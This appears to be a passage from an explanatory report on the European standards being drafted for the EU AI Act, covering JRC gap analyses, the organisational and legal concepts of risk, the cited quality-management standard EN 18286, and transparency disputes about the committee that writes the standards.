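Comments on the draft may not fix these problems soon. DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July. CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards that allows a draft to skip the final vote if it receives a positive vote at this stage. In that case, JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A fuller treatment of agents might then have to wait for the second edition.

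A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards, still lists prEN 18282 as under development. CEN-CENELEC forecasts publication on 12 January 2027, less than seven weeks before the Commission's standardisation request expires. The Commission would still have to assess and cite the standard.

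## Gaps between the AI Act and existing standards

The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity. JRC scientists began looking for gaps in the other nine when the Act was still a proposal. They compared its requirements with existing standards on the same subjects and noted what the standards lacked.

### Four comparisons, 2021 to 2024

In 2021, Stefano Nativi and Sarah de Nigris of the JRC made the first map of how existing AI standards match the Commission's proposed AI Act. In *AI Watch*, published in January 2023, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues then examined eight documents from IEEE, an international engineers' association that writes its own standards. Many of the documents were still drafts at the time.

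The JRC scientists found more usable material in IEEE's drafts than in the ISO/IEC standards on some points. IEEE's draft on algorithmic bias, P7003, was well ahead of the ISO/IEC equivalent. Its draft on transparency, P7001, included advice for developers on recording a system's decisions and internal states so that experts could investigate incidents. P7001 also defined levels of transparency, the highest of which required explanations that developers might be able to produce only with experimental methods. The scientists judged that the Act did not strictly require these levels and that the Commission wanted standards to contain established methods.

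IEEE 7000, the most interesting of the eight standards, gives developers a process for turning ethical values into traceable product requirements. Soler Garrido and colleagues found it more prescriptive and more focused on the product than the other international standards they had reviewed. But it concentrates on the initial design, so standards writers would have had to extend it to cover deployment, operation and monitoring after sale.

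In their May 2023 gap analysis, Soler Garrido and colleagues examined the standards that JTC 21 was considering. They found that international standards already covered part of the Act's requirements and that JTC 21 planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps. This was encouraging, but those gaps would remain at least until the planned standards were completed.

In January 2023 the scientists thought the Act's standards would rely heavily on international work, but by October 2024 they expected much less from it. In its 2024 brief, the Joint Research Centre counted 37 standardisation activities in JTC 21 and expected a small subset, mostly written in Europe, to contain most of the horizontal requirements. The main obstacle to using more international work was its concept of risk.

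### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. These are the objectives of the organisation that applies the standard. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

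An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A company uses software to sort 10,000 job applications a year. Among the applicants are 300 qualified people with career breaks, and the software wrongly rejects 120 of them. Other qualified people fill the vacancies, so the company loses nothing on its hires and has only complaints to worry about. Suppose one in 200 wrongly rejected applicants complains, and each complaint costs the company €20,000. Its expected loss is

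120 × 1/200 × €20,000 = €12,000 a year.

If the software saves €400,000 a year, a risk manager would reasonably call this a low risk. Now suppose that each of the 120 would have had a one in five chance of the job, and that missing it costs €10,000 in pay before the person finds other work. Their expected loss is

120 × 1/5 × €10,000 = €240,000 a year,

which is twenty times the company's. A correction to the software that costs €50,000 a year is a waste of money on the first calculation and cheap on the second. The people hired instead do gain something, but their gain does not compensate the rejected applicants, each of whom has a right not to suffer discrimination.

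The company's figure also depends on how many people complain, and rejected applicants rarely learn the reason. If the error becomes harder to notice, the company's risk falls while the harm to applicants stays the same. An organisation that manages only its own risk therefore has the least reason to act on errors its victims cannot see.

A conscientious company could make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and the ISO/IEC approach would then lead it to much the same decisions as the Act. But the company could also leave that objective out, so following such a standard cannot show compliance with a legal duty.

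Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for setting up a management system for AI, but the European Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. It therefore ruled the standard unsuitable for Article 17 and asked CEN and CENELEC for a new one. The scientists considered several technical and organisational clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 relevant and said a European standard could refer to them.

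### Processes, guidance and older techniques

Standards for organisations tend to regulate how a company works, but a company with excellent procedures can still sell a bad product. The 2024 brief therefore calls for standards that cover a product from the first idea, when developers can already identify some risks, to monitoring and updates after sale.

Many existing documents also consist of guidance. A provider who reads that it "should consider" testing for bias can decide against it and still claim to have followed the document. The Joint Research Centre scientists pointed out that documents containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. They warned just as firmly against setting too many requirements, especially abstract ones, which would burden providers without telling them what to do. JTC 21 still plans some purely informative documents. StandICT.eu's *Overview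 and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one that will explain how the harmonised standards fit together but will not give a presumption of conformity.

In 2024 the Joint Research Centre scientists noted that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. The Commission's request for standards leaves out the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose models, but the standards must still work for high-risk systems containing such a model, such as a recruitment assistant that reads CVs.

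The scientists want standards writers to take full account of the newest techniques. However, the request calls only for accepted good practice, and the scientists used a similar test in 2023 to set aside P7001's most ambitious explanations. For much of generative AI, accepted practice barely exists yet. Standards writers can require a provider to investigate the risks of a generative component, but they will struggle to name a proven method for reducing them.

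### What was missing in each area

The position in eight of the ten areas, according to the 2024 brief and the January 2023 study, was as follows.

| Area | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | ISO/IEC work centred on organisations; IEEE 7000; standards under other EU product safety laws | A process for finding, reducing and testing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
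| Data | ISO/IEC work serving organisational objectives; IEEE's draft on bias | Measures tied to risks to people; criteria for representative, correct and complete data |
| Record keeping | Standards for logging formats; advice in P7001 | A minimum set of data and rules for a logging plan |
| Transparency | An ISO/IEC taxonomy in preparation | Requirements for what to tell deployers, in a form they can understand |
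| Human oversight | Parts of P7001; ISO/IEC work in progress | Rules for choosing oversight measures and testing whether they work |
| Accuracy | Standards in preparation for language and vision systems | General rules for choosing and justifying metrics and thresholds |
| Quality management | ISO/IEC 42001; quality standards for other regulated products | A focus on the Act's risks and on the whole life of the product |
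| Conformity assessment | The ISO CASCO toolbox, a general set of rules for assessors | Procedures for AI, and criteria for the competence of assessors |

In nearly every row, as with logging and robustness, the scientists propose that the standard should specify how a provider must choose a measure, what the measure must achieve and what evidence the provider must keep.

Human oversight is a good test case for this remedy, because a company can easily put a person in front of a screen without gaining any control over the system. The brief calls for tests of whether oversight prevents harm, with real people taking part where necessary. The maker of the CV-sorting software could insert 50 plainly wrong rankings into recruiters' normal work and count how many they correct. If they correct 20, the maker learns that they missed 30, which a description of the user interface would not have shown.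 A standard could specify how to run such a trial. Whether 20 out of 50 is good enough is a different kind of question, which comes up again in the draft on risk management.

### The first cited standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The standard sets out how AI providers in any sector should define, run and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It was the first standard for the AI Act to be cited in the Official Journal. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect from 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

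Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 do not have to start from scratch. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes a mapping between the Act's obligations and an ISO/IEC 42001 system, and says that other companies can extend their existing quality systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone still gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

Standards arrived first for quality management, the area furthest from the product. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, not its training data or human oversight, and a provider's quality system will have to refer to standards on those subjects that are not yet final. In October 2026, providers still had no cited standard for any requirement that applies to the AI system itself.

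In 2024 the Joint Research Centre blamed much of the slow pace on the difficulty of agreeing which new standards to write and what each should cover, which had tested "the limits of decision-making processes" in the committees. Officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 still found problems with their structure, scope and level of technical detail, and with how the standards fitted together. This added to the delay, because experts who had spent years on a draft had to reopen questions they had hoped were settled.

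Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In October 2026 it proposed a reform of the whole European standards system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the aims as faster work and better representation of smaller companies. These aims may conflict, since agreement among more participants usually takes longer.

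### How much risk is acceptable

The scientists found the widest gap in risk management, and they called for clear requirements. JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the levels.

Suppose two companies want to sell identical CV-sorting software. It wrongly rejects 40% of qualified applicants with career breaks and 15% of other qualified applicants, a difference of 25 percentage points. The first company accepts a difference of up to 10 points, and the second accepts up to 30. The first must therefore improve its software before selling it, while the second can sell it as it is. An assessor could check that each company had set a criterion and applied it, but would find it much harder to show that the second company's criterion was too lax.

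According to the 2024 brief, standards should set explicit requirements for both "the processes and outcomes to be achieved". The draft covers processes well but outcomes poorly. The European Commission will also assess the finished standards against a checklist that requires wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the draft does not fit well with that requirement.

It is hard to see what number JTC 21 could have set, because prEN 18228 has to cover both CV-sorting software and software that controls a medical device, and a tolerable error rate for one has no bearing on the other. Under the same checklist, standards writers should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, and a fixed limit on unequal treatment would come very close to doing that. JTC 21 could still narrow the provider's freedom without fixing a number, for example by requiring providers to set the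 criterion before they see the test results and to compare it with the error rate of human recruiters. Sector-specific standards could then set actual limits where enough experience exists.

### Whether standards can cover fundamental rights

Some critics doubt that better drafting would solve the problem. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, object that complying with fundamental rights is different from complying with product safety rules. An engineer can measure how hot a kettle's handle gets and compare that with the temperature that burns skin. No similar measurement shows whether a 25-point difference between groups of applicants is discrimination. Under EU equality law, a court decides that on the facts of the case, and the answer can depend on whether the employer had a legitimate aim and whether a less harmful method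 was available.

The 2024 brief acknowledges that fundamental rights are a new element for standards modelled on product safety. Its implied reply is that standards writers need not define discrimination. It asks instead for processes that uncover the relevant risks, and for documented evidence that the provider identified them and tested its remedies. Measured error rates for each group would greatly help a court judge the CV-sorting software.

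This is a good defence of having standards but a weaker one of their legal effect. A provider that follows the process in a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, even though nobody has yet answered the question about rights. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected applicant can still sue under equality law. But the authority that supervises the Act would have to rebut the presumption, and a standard that sets no levels gives it little basis for doing so.

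If standards involve judgements of this kind, it matters who writes them. The European Ombudsman raised this in its letter to the Commission, noting that the public cannot see JTC 21's agendas and minutes, although its standards may affect fundamental rights. The campaigners who brought the complaint also wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

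The European Commission replied that it could not publish the experts' affiliations because it did not have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission also cited a survey, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the claim that large companies dominate, and so is the fact that an association of small businesses convenes the working group on risk and quality management. But an independent expert may be a consultant with an industrial client, which is what the campaigners wanted to find out, and the number of experts from each group does not show who drafts the text.

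The Commission now accepts that a 2024 Court of Justice judgment, *Public.Resource.Org*, obliges it to disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law. In the Commission's view, harmonised standards become part of EU law only once they are cited, as EN 18286 was in October 2026. On this reasoning, people can request the finished standard, but drafts, minutes and experts' contributions remain confidential.

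European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho was not satisfied, and in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she called on the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that write the standards. The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to act, and the Commission does not run CEN and CENELEC. But the Commission decides what goes into a standardisation request, and if it has to extend or replace the current one, it could make disclosure of experts' interests a condition.
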